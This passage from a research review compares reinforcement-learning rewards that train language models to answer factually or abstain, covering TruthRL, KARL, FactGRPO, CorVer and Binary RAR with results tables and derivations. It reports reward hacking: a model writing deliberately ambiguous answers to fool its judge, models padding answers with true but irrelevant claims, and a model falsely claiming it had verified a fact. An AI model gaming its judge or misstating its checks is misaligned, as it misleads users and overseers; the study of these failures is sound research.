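Under the three-way reward, an abstention's advantage is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, because the group's mean reward is then below zero. This matches the break-even confidence of 50% for these reward values. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the effective threshold of Wang and colleagues' reward from 10% to about 26%, but it leaves the three-way reward's threshold at 50% because the rewards for correct and wrong answers are equally far from 0.

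The two rewards also differ on questions the model never gets right. If a group contains one abstention and three wrong answers, the binary reward gives every answer −1 and the model learns nothing from that group. The three-way reward gives the abstention an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

### Results in the two conditions

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions designed for systems that retrieve documents. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets: NaturalQuestions, which consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. In the retrieval condition, the passages came from up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG and from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the other sets. In both conditions, they prompted the models to answer "I don't know" if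 uncertain.

The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over the four sets. The remaining questions in each case are abstentions.

| Model and condition | Before: correct | Before: wrong | Binary: correct | Binary: wrong | TruthRL: correct | TruthRL: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no passages | 32.1 | 53.1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 31.0 | 20.5 |
| Llama, passages | 37.7 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 18.8 |
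| Qwen, no passages | 22.7 | 61.4 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 18.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen, passages | 38.6 | 46.5 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 14.6 |

Without passages, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and reduced its correct answers by only about one per hundred questions. Llama abstained on 49% of questions, up from 15%, and was right on 60% of those it attempted, up from 38%. R-Tuning, a supervised method that trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge, lost more correct answers. Qwen trained with R-Tuning and tested without passages was wrong on 11.3% of questions but right on only 9.8%, about half the share it got right with TruthRL.

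Wei and colleagues' main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This net score is also the average training reward, so TruthRL has an advantage on this measure over methods that optimize something else. Two other language models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, judged the trained Llama's answers on CRAG. The net scores from their judgments were within three points of the training judge's 37.2, so the improvement does not depend on using that particular judge.

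The caution carried over less well to harder questions. On MuSiQue without passages, the trained Llama was right on 8.2% of questions and wrong on 16.0%. A model that answered only when it had at least a 50% chance of being right would, on average, give no more wrong answers than correct ones. Abstaining on every question would have earned a better net score.

CRAG also includes comparison questions, such as whether a whale or a giraffe has the longer gestation period. On these, TruthRL raised the share of correct answers from about 50% to 69%, while abstentions rose only from 11% to 15%. A random guess between two options is right half the time, which is the break-even confidence, so the reward gives the model little reason to abstain.

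### Why accuracy rose only with passages

The three-way reward raised accuracy only for Llama with passages. Qwen's accuracy with passages fell by one point. The binary runs help to explain this, because they show how much accuracy training can add when nothing encourages abstention. For Llama, binary training added 14.5 points with passages and 4.6 without. Accuracy under the three-way reward was 7.8 and 5.7 points lower than under the binary reward, since some abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. This loss was smaller than the gain from binary training only with passages. For Qwen, binary training added 9.3 points with passages and 5.9 without, and accuracy under the three-way reward was about 10 points lower than under the binary reward in each condition.

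Training probably had more room to improve the model when passages were supplied, because a model can learn to find answers that are in the text and use that skill on new questions. Without passages, it can only get better at recalling what it has already stored. Some CRAG questions also ask about facts that change quickly, such as whether Drake or Taylor Swift has more plays on Spotify, so an answer that was correct when the model learned it may be out of date.

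Wei and colleagues do not state whether they trained a separate model for each condition, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. They say only that they trained on CRAG and tested in both conditions. Their discussion of ordinary supervised training suggests separate models, because they attribute its poor closed-book accuracy to training on answers that the model did not know. But in *TruthRL CRAG*, a public copy of the training data, the first ten questions all come with retrieved passages and a prompt that refers to them. If a single model was trained on such data and tested in both conditions, it was never trained to answer from memory, and a large closed-book gain would be surprising. The closed-book results would then show that caution learned with passages carries over to questions without them.

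### No reward for using the passages

The retrieval condition is less strict than a grounded task. TruthRL tells the model in the prompt that the references may not help and lets it answer from them "or your own knowledge". The judge never sees the passages. In the earlier example of a catalogue entry that misprints 2001 as 2011, TruthRL would reward a model for answering 2001 from memory and penalize it for following the entry. This makes sense when the passages come from a web search and may contain errors.

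However, the reward does not encourage attribution, because a correct answer earns the same point whether it came from a retrieved passage, the model's training or a guess.

Wei and colleagues give an example of a verdict they consider accurate. The question was how many times the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model found one passage that mentioned four Grammys without naming this category, and another that mentioned a nomination. It answered zero because no passage mentioned a win. The judge marked this correct because the stored answer was that Lizzo had never won. However, the passages did not establish that the answer was zero, and the same reasoning would have produced a false answer if she had won and the passages had omitted it. Some rewards covered later penalize a correct answer that lacks evidence.

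### How judging errors affect abstention

The judge treats the stored answers as correct, so a mistake in the data becomes a mistake in the reward. One CRAG question, dated March 2024, asks what percentage of the previous season's Formula 1 races Max Verstappen won. The stored answer is 82.61%, or 19 out of 23. The 2023 season had 22 races because the organizers cancelled one, so the true figure is 86.4%, and a model that answered correctly would lose a point.

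A judge that often rejects correct answers also makes abstention more attractive. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model judge with a program that matched strings of text, the trained Llama abstained on 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. For example, the stored answer to a question about how many Olympic gold medals Usain Bolt holds is "an eight-time olympic gold medallist", so the answer "8" would fail an exact match. If a judge rejects half of all correct answers, even a model certain of the answer has only a 50% chance of earning the point, so on average it gains nothing by answering.

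### Labelling questions as unknown in advance

Wei and colleagues also tried a "knowledge-enhanced" reward, which gave 1 point for "I don't know" and −1 for any other response when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled the question as out of knowledge if none was correct. The other questions kept the three-way reward.

This variant did slightly worse. With passages, Llama's average net score fell from 25.6 to 23.2, because its correct answers fell from 44.4% to 42.1% while its wrong answers stayed at about 19%. The extra point could have little effect, because GRPO's rescaling cancels it in any group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers. The researchers also assigned the labels before training, so if the model later learns to answer a question labelled as unknown, the reward counts its correct answer as an error.

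Methods that relied more on data collected in advance did even worse. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, gave Llama a net score of −10.1. Repeating the training with new pairs built from the updated model raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but a fourth round reduced it to −2.0.

Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning did not help either. Llama's net score on CRAG was between 35.6 and 37.0 with the three versions of this reward, and 37.2 with the three-way reward alone. A later section includes an independent test of *KnowRL*, which also scores the reasoning.

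### KARL: estimating knowledge during training

Gao, Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University argue in *KARL* (2026) that a fixed three-way reward teaches abstention too early because it doesn't adjust to the model's changing knowledge. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only abstentions and wrong answers. Training on these groups makes abstention more likely before the model has learned to reliably recall facts that it can recall only some of the time. They call this the "abstention trap". In their closed-book run with a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All its answers then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

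Wei and colleagues used the same batch size, but their models avoided the trap and continued to answer. One difference is that they let the model reason before answering, whereas Gao and colleagues required an immediate answer to factual questions.

KARL uses each group of eight answers to estimate what the model currently knows. If at least one answer is correct, correct answers get 1, and abstentions and wrong answers both get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. In the earlier group of four, which had one correct answer, the abstention's advantage would be −0.58 instead of 0.30.

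This reward lowers the threshold for answering. In groups with five attempts and three abstentions, abstaining has a positive average advantage only if the model's chance of being right is below about 23%, compared with 50% under TruthRL. But abstention can still reinforce itself, because the threshold rises as the model makes fewer attempts and so has fewer chances to produce a correct answer. With two attempts and six abstentions, the threshold is about 35%.

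Gao and colleagues counter this by training in two stages. In the first, which lasts for half of the training, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward. The table shows closed-book results on NaturalQuestions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages of all questions.

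| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

KARL's reward alone did little better than TruthRL's, so most of the improvement came from the mixed first stage. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

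The binary result also shows that closed-book accuracy can rise far more than it did in the TruthRL experiments. Gao and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same collection, which may account for part of the 17.6-point gain. But accuracy also rose by 10 points on biomedical questions the model had not trained on, so some of the improvement extended beyond that collection.

Whether KARL is better than TruthRL depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On NaturalQuestions, Llama has a higher net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) with KARL, 26.0 against 23.4. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 26.3% of these questions right and 24.2% wrong with KARL, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% with TruthRL's reward. Its net score is lower with KARL, 2.1 against 6.8, because fewer than half of the additional answers were correct. Gao and colleagues prefer a reliability score that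 penalizes heavy abstention more strongly, and KARL scores higher on it for Qwen, 51.3 against 26.0. On the three other factual datasets they tested, KARL had the higher net score for both models.

KARL's results also depend on group size and the difficulty of the training questions. With four answers per group instead of eight, Llama's accuracy fell to 32.2%. A smaller group is less likely to contain a correct answer, so KARL more often treats a question as unknown when the model could answer it. After training on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, Llama abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and was wrong on 51.0%.

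Gao and colleagues also found a form of reward hacking. When a language model judge classified each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention, the trained model learned to write ambiguous answers. The judge could count such an answer as correct if it contained the right fact and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for mistakes. The researchers therefore used a program to count any answer containing a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention, and sent only the remaining answers to the judge.

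### Adjusting the reward for abstention

A simpler way to make a model less cautious is to lower the reward for abstaining, but Gao and colleagues did not include this as a baseline. If correct answers still earn 1 and wrong answers −1, an abstention reward of *a* gives a break-even confidence of (*a* + 1)/2.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried several values on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. The results are percentages of all questions.

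| Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | Granite correct | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

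The formula predicts the lack of abstentions in the first row. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so guessing has as high an expected reward as abstaining even when the model knows nothing. With higher rewards for abstaining, Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78%, while Qwen's rose more gradually. Granite was right on about 45% of questions before training. If its confidence on most questions was near that level, raising the threshold from 37.5% to 50% would make it abstain on many of them at once. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be chance.

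The effect of an abstention reward also depends on what the model learned beforehand. Jha and colleagues first trained another copy of Granite to answer "I don't know" to the questions it had got wrong, and then applied reinforcement learning. On MedMCQA, this copy abstained on only 4% to 8% of questions at every abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a model prepared in the same way abstained on 44% of questions at a reward of −0.5 and 96% at 0. Without any preparation, Granite almost never abstained on the mathematics problems, and its abstention rate was zero after reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25.

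## Long answers from memory: rewarding the share and number of supported claims

A model writing a long answer can leave out one doubtful date and keep the rest, rather than abstain entirely. The all-or-nothing reward in the Peking University and Xiaomi study gives no credit for that improvement if another error remains. A graded reward gives partial credit according to how many claims are supported.

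*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduced a reward for the share and number of supported claims in answers to closed-book questions like "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" Later work, including *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), calls the method FactGRPO.

### From an answer to two counts

The judge is VeriScore, an automatic method from 2024 for measuring the factuality of long answers. A language model first extracts the claims that evidence could confirm. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a language model decides whether the results support it. T is the total number of claims extracted, and S is the number supported. Claims that the search results contradict and claims they don't mention both add to T but not to S.

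The search results are hidden evidence. When they fail to confirm a true claim, the model loses less reward than it would under an all-or-nothing rule. If an answer makes 20 true claims and the search fails to confirm one, the share term described below falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training. Chen and colleagues sent the extraction, search and checking requests in parallel to copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct running on 32 GPUs, and cut the time to under five seconds.

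### What each term prevents

The reward for a long answer is

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·R

R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are weights. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The share term, S/(1 + T), is close to the fraction of claims that are supported. The added 1 avoids division by zero, but it also favors longer answers when that fraction is the same. An answer with 4 of 5 claims supported gets 4/6, or 0.67, while one with 16 of 20 gets 16/21, or 0.76. A single supported claim gets only 0.5, so the model can't earn a full score with one safe sentence. The effect shrinks as answers grow, and going from 40 claims to 80 with the same fraction supported raises the term by only about 1%.

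The detail term, λ·log(1 + S), still rewards additional supported claims after that. With natural logarithms and λ = 0.1, it adds 0.16 to the shorter answer above and 0.28 to the longer one. It gives no credit for invented claims, unlike the claim count that the Peking University and Xiaomi team tried.

The formula also implies a break-even probability for each additional claim. If a new claim has probability p of being supported, the expected share term becomes (S + p)/(2 + T), which is higher than before when p > S/(1 + T). For the answer with 16 of 20 claims supported, the expected share term rises with any new claim that has more than a 76% chance of support. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 68%.

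Safe, general statements easily pass this test, whether or not they answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term, μ·R, is meant to prevent this. The starting model writes its own answer to the question, compares it with the answer being scored, and picks the better one. It is instructed to ignore length and not to check facts.

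The training algorithm is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If four answers had nearly equal shares of supported claims, that division could magnify a relevance bonus of 0.1 enough to dominate the update under ordinary GRPO, while Dr. GRPO leaves the bonus at 0.1.

### Results of the Meta study

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions written by Llama 4. For each of 3,000 questions, they sampled ten answers with reasoning and used the most precise one for supervised training. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning, sampling four answers per question. The table gives averages over six test sets of long questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

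| Reward | λ | μ | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Share only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Share and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Share and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
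| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model with the best factual scores has the lowest win rate. On inspection, the researchers found that it had inflated both its precision and its detail by adding true but less relevant statements. Adding the relevance term to the share term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points.

The main model uses a detail weight of zero, so its reward includes only the share and relevance terms. It still made 23% more supported claims than the starting model, and the hallucination rate per claim fell from 55% to 32%. At around 40 claims, the smoothing in the share term is too weak to explain the added detail. A more likely cause is the low threshold for adding safe claims, since the share term alone raised the number of supported claims to 30.

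Direct preference optimization reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. This comparison partly reflects the different training signals, because the preference pairs were chosen for precision and similar length, without testing relevance. The share-only row, with a win rate of 43.5%, is therefore the fairer comparison.

The answers about Bellevue Hospital illustrate the change. The starting model's answer named a founder, gave a founding date in 1738, put emergency visits at 170,000 a year, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model's answer gave 1736 as the founding year and called the emergency department one of the busiest in the city, without giving a number of visits. It also gave the hospital's address twice and ended with a paragraph of general praise.

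The reward and the test results both came from VeriScore, though it used a different language model for each, and no people checked the answers. Independent results are mixed. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, found that a VeriScore reward helped Llama-3.1-8B but not Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. Amatya and colleagues (covered in a later section) used a much shorter training run and did not reproduce the gains. They also found that the reward still gives credit for true but irrelevant claims.

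A general reward for detail also doesn't identify which facts are missing. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the Peking University and Xiaomi team, examined this problem. It combined the detail and relevance terms with an all-or-nothing support score, and measured how well answers covered a checklist of key points for each question. Training with the support score alone lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage from 46% to 33%. With the detail and relevance terms added, coverage was 42%. The added terms helped an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model less, and its coverage still fell from 36% to 22%.

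Rewarding coverage of the checklist directly can instead lead to more answers with unsupported claims. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the checklists, which can therefore include facts that a small model never learned. When coverage was the only reward, Qwen3-4B's coverage rose to 55%, but the share of its answers with no unsupported claims fell from 21% to 10%.

### A checklist of what the model already knows

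A checklist can avoid this problem if it contains only facts that the model can already state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu built such checklists in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, and did all the searching before training began. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the starting model, extracted the claims and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. They removed duplicates and minor points and kept the supported claims as the checklist, which had about 11 items per question for Qwen2.5-14B.

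During training, a small judge marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two scores follow:

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

These scores cover only what is on the checklist, so the model could add inventions about anything else. To discourage that, Li and colleagues trained a second model to estimate from its own knowledge how likely a claim is to be true. They used the starting model's claims that Wikipedia had supported or refuted as examples. The truthfulness score is the average estimate over all claims in the answer. In the best version, the factual reward is

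¼·recall + ¼·precision + ½·truthfulness

Suppose a checklist has ten items, and an answer states six correctly, gets one wrong and omits three. Recall is 0.6 and precision is 6/7, or about 0.86. If the average truthfulness estimate is 0.8, the factual reward is 0.76. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalize bad formatting and excessive length.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the pretrained model. FActScore here is the score for supported claims in biographies. LongWiki is a set of long questions based on Wikipedia. Its recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%. GPT-4.1 judged the win rate against the starting model on LongFact.

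| Reward | FActScore (%) | LongWiki recall (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.8 | 66.1 | 43.5 | – |
| FActScore as the reward | 54.8 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 54.7 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.8 | 42.4 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 36.8 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 94.6 |

With the checklist alone, the model covered slightly more and made slightly more errors. With truthfulness alone, it became accurate and terse. Combining the two improved both recall and precision.

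The win rates overstate the improvement because the starting model had no instruction training and saw only ten worked examples. The instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, already had a FActScore of 61.1%, and applying the method to it raised the score to 65.0%. On LongFact, its recall rose from 41% to 69% and its precision from 79% to 81%, so most of that gain was in the number of supported claims.

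Without live search, a training step takes about 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 seconds when FActScore computes the reward with online searches. Preparing the checklists and judges takes about 20 hours on four GPUs, and the faster steps save that much elapsed time after about 78 steps. Li and colleagues describe these materials as permanently reusable, even for models of other sizes. But a checklist records what one model could state, and they built separate checklists for each of the three model sizes they trained.

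A false claim passes if the truthfulness model scores it as plausible, because the method doesn't look claims up. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the version for Qwen2.5-14B classified 83% correctly. Its training data also left out claims that Wikipedia could neither support nor refute, which made up almost a third of the 14B model's claims on the Wikipedia-based training questions. During training, the average truthfulness score rose from about 0.85 to 0.95, while precision on LongFact rose only from 68.5% to 70.4%. The two measures use different questions, but the gap suggests that the score overstates accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their method could reinforce the starting model's mistakes and can't teach new facts.

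### Counting how often names occur together

CorVer (short for "Corpus Verify") replaces the judge's verdict with a count of how often words occur together in Wikipedia. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe that a sentence is more likely to be true if its subject and object often appear near each other there. A model with 0.5 billion parameters extracts the first subject and object in each sentence. An index then counts how often their words occur together, and the count determines the reward.

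| Times the words occur together | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |
| No usable pair or count | 0 |

The final answer also earns 2 points if it matches a stored answer and −1 if it doesn't, and there is a point for correct formatting. For each token, the total is

token reward = correctness + format + reward for its sentence

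CorVer applies each sentence's reward only to the tokens in that sentence, so a false sentence can get a lower reward than the true ones around it.

Fan and colleagues trained and tested CorVer on short questions, with brief reasoning before each answer. Averaged over Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy on five test sets rose from 30.5% to 35.5%. Training took 1 hour 49 minutes on one GPU. The method from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, which checks each sentence with a neural network, took about 10 hours and reached 32.0%.

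The sentence rewards account for much of the gain in a test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model answered 57.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly before training, 59.6% after training with only the correctness and format rewards, and 66.2% with the sentence rewards added. Averaging the sentence rewards over the whole response lowered accuracy to 63.5%.

The counts are a rough guide to truth. The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 81% of those with a count of at least 20, which earned a reward, were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero, which received the heaviest penalty.

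CorVer does not check the relation between the two names, so reversing a fact can leave its reward unchanged. The sentence "Michigan won the championship by defeating Seton Hall" received +0.1 because the names occur together 389 times. A sentence saying that Seton Hall defeated Michigan would get the same count. CorVer also does not check details outside the first pair. One response said that the Philadelphia Flyers beat the Buffalo Sabres in the 1975 Stanley Cup Finals with a game 5 victory on May 19. The sentence received +0.1, although the deciding game was game 6, on May 27.

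Stricter checks made the results worse. For sentences with high counts, also requiring the relation's words to appear lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 66.2% to 61.3%. Scoring each sentence by its rarest pair gave about the same result. But a count can catch errors that a language model misses. GPT-4o-mini accepted 11777 as the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, but the correct code is 11779, and 11777 never occurs together with Ronkonkoma in the index.

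It is unclear how well CorVer would work for long answers. It relies on a stored answer to correct misleading counts, and removing the correctness reward lowered TriviaQA accuracy to 59.0%. A biography has no single stored answer that could correct the counts. The share of facts in Llama's reasoning that were supported did rise from 83.7% to 85.0%, but each response contained fewer than two checkable facts on average.

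### Abstention and attribution

These rewards encourage a model to leave out doubtful claims but give it almost no reason to decline a whole question. "I don't know" contains no claims, so its share and detail terms are both zero in the formula from Chen and colleagues, the same as for an answer with only false claims. An answer with any claim that has some chance of being supported therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, unless the relevance judge rates the abstention higher.

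An abstention also scores zero for recall, precision and truthfulness in the main version of Li and colleagues' reward. They tried a variant in which the truthfulness model scores only claims that the checklist doesn't cover, and an answer with no such claims gets the full truthfulness score. Taken literally, that rule gives "I don't know" half of the maximum factual reward. The trained model did not end up abstaining on everything, and it still beat the starting model in 91% of comparisons on LongFact.

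CorVer gives an abstention the same correctness reward as a wrong answer, −1. Abstaining has only the advantage of avoiding the sentence penalty of up to 0.2. With the usual weights, that advantage disappears once the model has about a 7% chance of being right.

These rewards don't train the model to attribute its claims either. Only the judge has access to the search results, Wikipedia passages and word counts, and the model gets no reward for naming a source. In the Bellevue example, the trained model states in its reasoning that the hospital's address should be correct "as I've verified it before". The model could not look anything up, but this false assurance did not lower its reward because VeriScore evaluates only the final answer.

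## Long answers from memory: one point only if nothing is contradicted

Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives a long answer 1 point if a judge finds no conflict between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, proposed it as an alternative to graded rewards such as VeriScore, which a model can raise by making fewer or more generic claims. The Peking University and Xiaomi reward is also all-or-nothing, but it fails an answer for any claim that the documents don't support, while Binary RAR fails an answer only for a contradiction.

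### Checking an answer in one pass

The training requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 picked out the requests that called for checkable facts. Before training, the researchers ran a Google search for each request, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped requests with fewer than three reliable pages.

During training, BM25, a keyword-ranking method, picks eight passages of up to 512 tokens from the saved pages. The judge, Qwen3-32B, receives these passages, the request and the whole answer, and returns a brief reason and a score of 0 or 1. Scoring an answer takes one call to the judge, whereas VeriScore extracts the claims and runs searches for each one.

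The judge's instructions define wrong dates, numbers, names, places, causes and source attributions as errors, but not omissions or added background that the passages don't mention. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the model to name its sources, because it can lose the point for a wrong attribution and gets no credit for a correct one.

### Contradiction and support

Under Binary RAR, gaps in the evidence don't cause entirely true answers to fail, as they do under a rule that demands support.

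The reward also lets through invented claims that the passages don't address, such as a made-up page count for Kalai's dissertation. If the passages would contradict half of a model's inventions, an answer with one invention passes half the time, and an answer with three passes one time in eight. The reward is weakest on obscure subjects, where the passages contain little that could contradict a false claim.

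The two rules also differ when the search fails. If the passages are irrelevant, Binary RAR gives every answer in the group 1 point, so the model learns nothing from that group. A rule that requires support would fail every answer that made a factual claim and pass any that made none, which would teach the model to avoid factual claims.

### What the KL penalty preserves

Neither all-or-nothing rule rewards detail, so something else has to keep answers informative. In Binary RAR, the KL penalty does this, as a short derivation shows. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation in general form.

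For one question, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training seeks the probabilities that maximize the average reward minus the penalty:

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a constant m to the condition for a maximum. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

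r(y) − β·[ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + m = 0

Since β and m are the same for every answer, solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a binary reward, the optimum multiplies the probability of every error-free answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the others unchanged before dividing by Z. If a share s of the starting model's answers is error-free, the share at the optimum is

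s·exp(1/β) / (s·exp(1/β) + 1 − s)

Suppose 40% of answers start error-free and β is 0.5. The factor is e², or about 7.39, and the share of error-free answers rises to 2.96/(2.96 + 0.6), or about 83%. The average reward is then 0.83 and the penalty 0.20, which leaves 0.63. Eliminating every error would raise the reward to 1 and the penalty to 0.46, which leaves 0.54.

At the optimum, the probabilities of all error-free answers are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. If the starting model was three times as likely to give a detailed error-free answer as a terse one, the optimal model is too. This is the theoretical result in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which uses it to explain why the model keeps its other abilities.

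A graded reward changes those odds. Suppose two answers are entirely true, but the search results confirm all 20 claims in a generic one and only 16 of 20 in a more specific one. If the reward is the share of claims confirmed, the generic answer scores 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the generic answer by e², or about 7.39.

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the optimum for this case, ignoring clipping. All rewarded answers still share one factor, but in the example above the optimum for the first round of training would be about 97.5% error-free answers instead of 83%. The standard deviation shrinks as success rises, so the optimum is even higher in later rounds.

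### When the optimum is out of reach

The derivation assumes that the model can set the probability of each answer independently. A real model uses the same weights for every answer, so it may be unable to reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined this with simple models that choose each token based only on the previous one. For all eight starting models, the outputs lost almost all their variety as the share of valid outputs approached 100%. Other models of this kind came much closer to the ideal distribution but produced fewer valid outputs.

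The direction of the KL penalty allows such a collapse. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the penalty discourages answers that were unlikely under the starting model, but doesn't directly penalize dropping likely ones. If the starting model gives a particular terse reply 5% of the time, the penalty for giving it every time is β·ln(20), or about 3β. With β at 0.003, that is less than 0.01 points.

### An abstention earns the full point

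Under Binary RAR, "I don't know" earns 1 point because it contradicts nothing. A correct answer also earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0, so the reward alone never favours answering over abstaining, however confident the model is. The break-even confidence is 100%, compared with 50% under TruthRL's reward and 10% under the short-answer reward from Peking University and Xiaomi.

The updates don't always push toward abstention, though. If a group of eight contains five correct answers, one abstention and two wrong answers, the correct answers and the abstention each have an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong answers each have −1.73. Training therefore reinforces each correct answer as strongly as the abstention.

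On a new question, the model may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, in which case it can only adjust how often it attempts an answer. If its attempts are right with probability p, training to the optimum multiplies the model's odds of abstaining by exp((1 − p)/β). Suppose the starting model abstains 4% of the time and β is 0.1. Abstention rises to about 10% on a question where 90% of its attempts are right, and to about 96% on one where 37.5% are right. The reward never penalizes abstention, but with the KL penalty, training increases it mainly where mistakes are likely.

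These values of β are illustrative. The experiments used far smaller ones, 0.001 and 0.003. Taken at face value, the formula at 0.003 would make the model abstain more than half the time on any question it had more than about a 1% chance of getting wrong. The trained model abstained much less than that, so training must have stopped well before the optimum. The limited training probably helped the penalty keep the model answering.

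### Results against graded rewards and fixed data

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B for about 2,000 steps, with eight answers to each request. They compared Binary RAR with supervised training and direct preference optimization, both of which used answers that the model had written before training and that scored well on VeriScore. They also compared it with reinforcement learning that used either VeriScore or a language model's rating of general quality as the reward.

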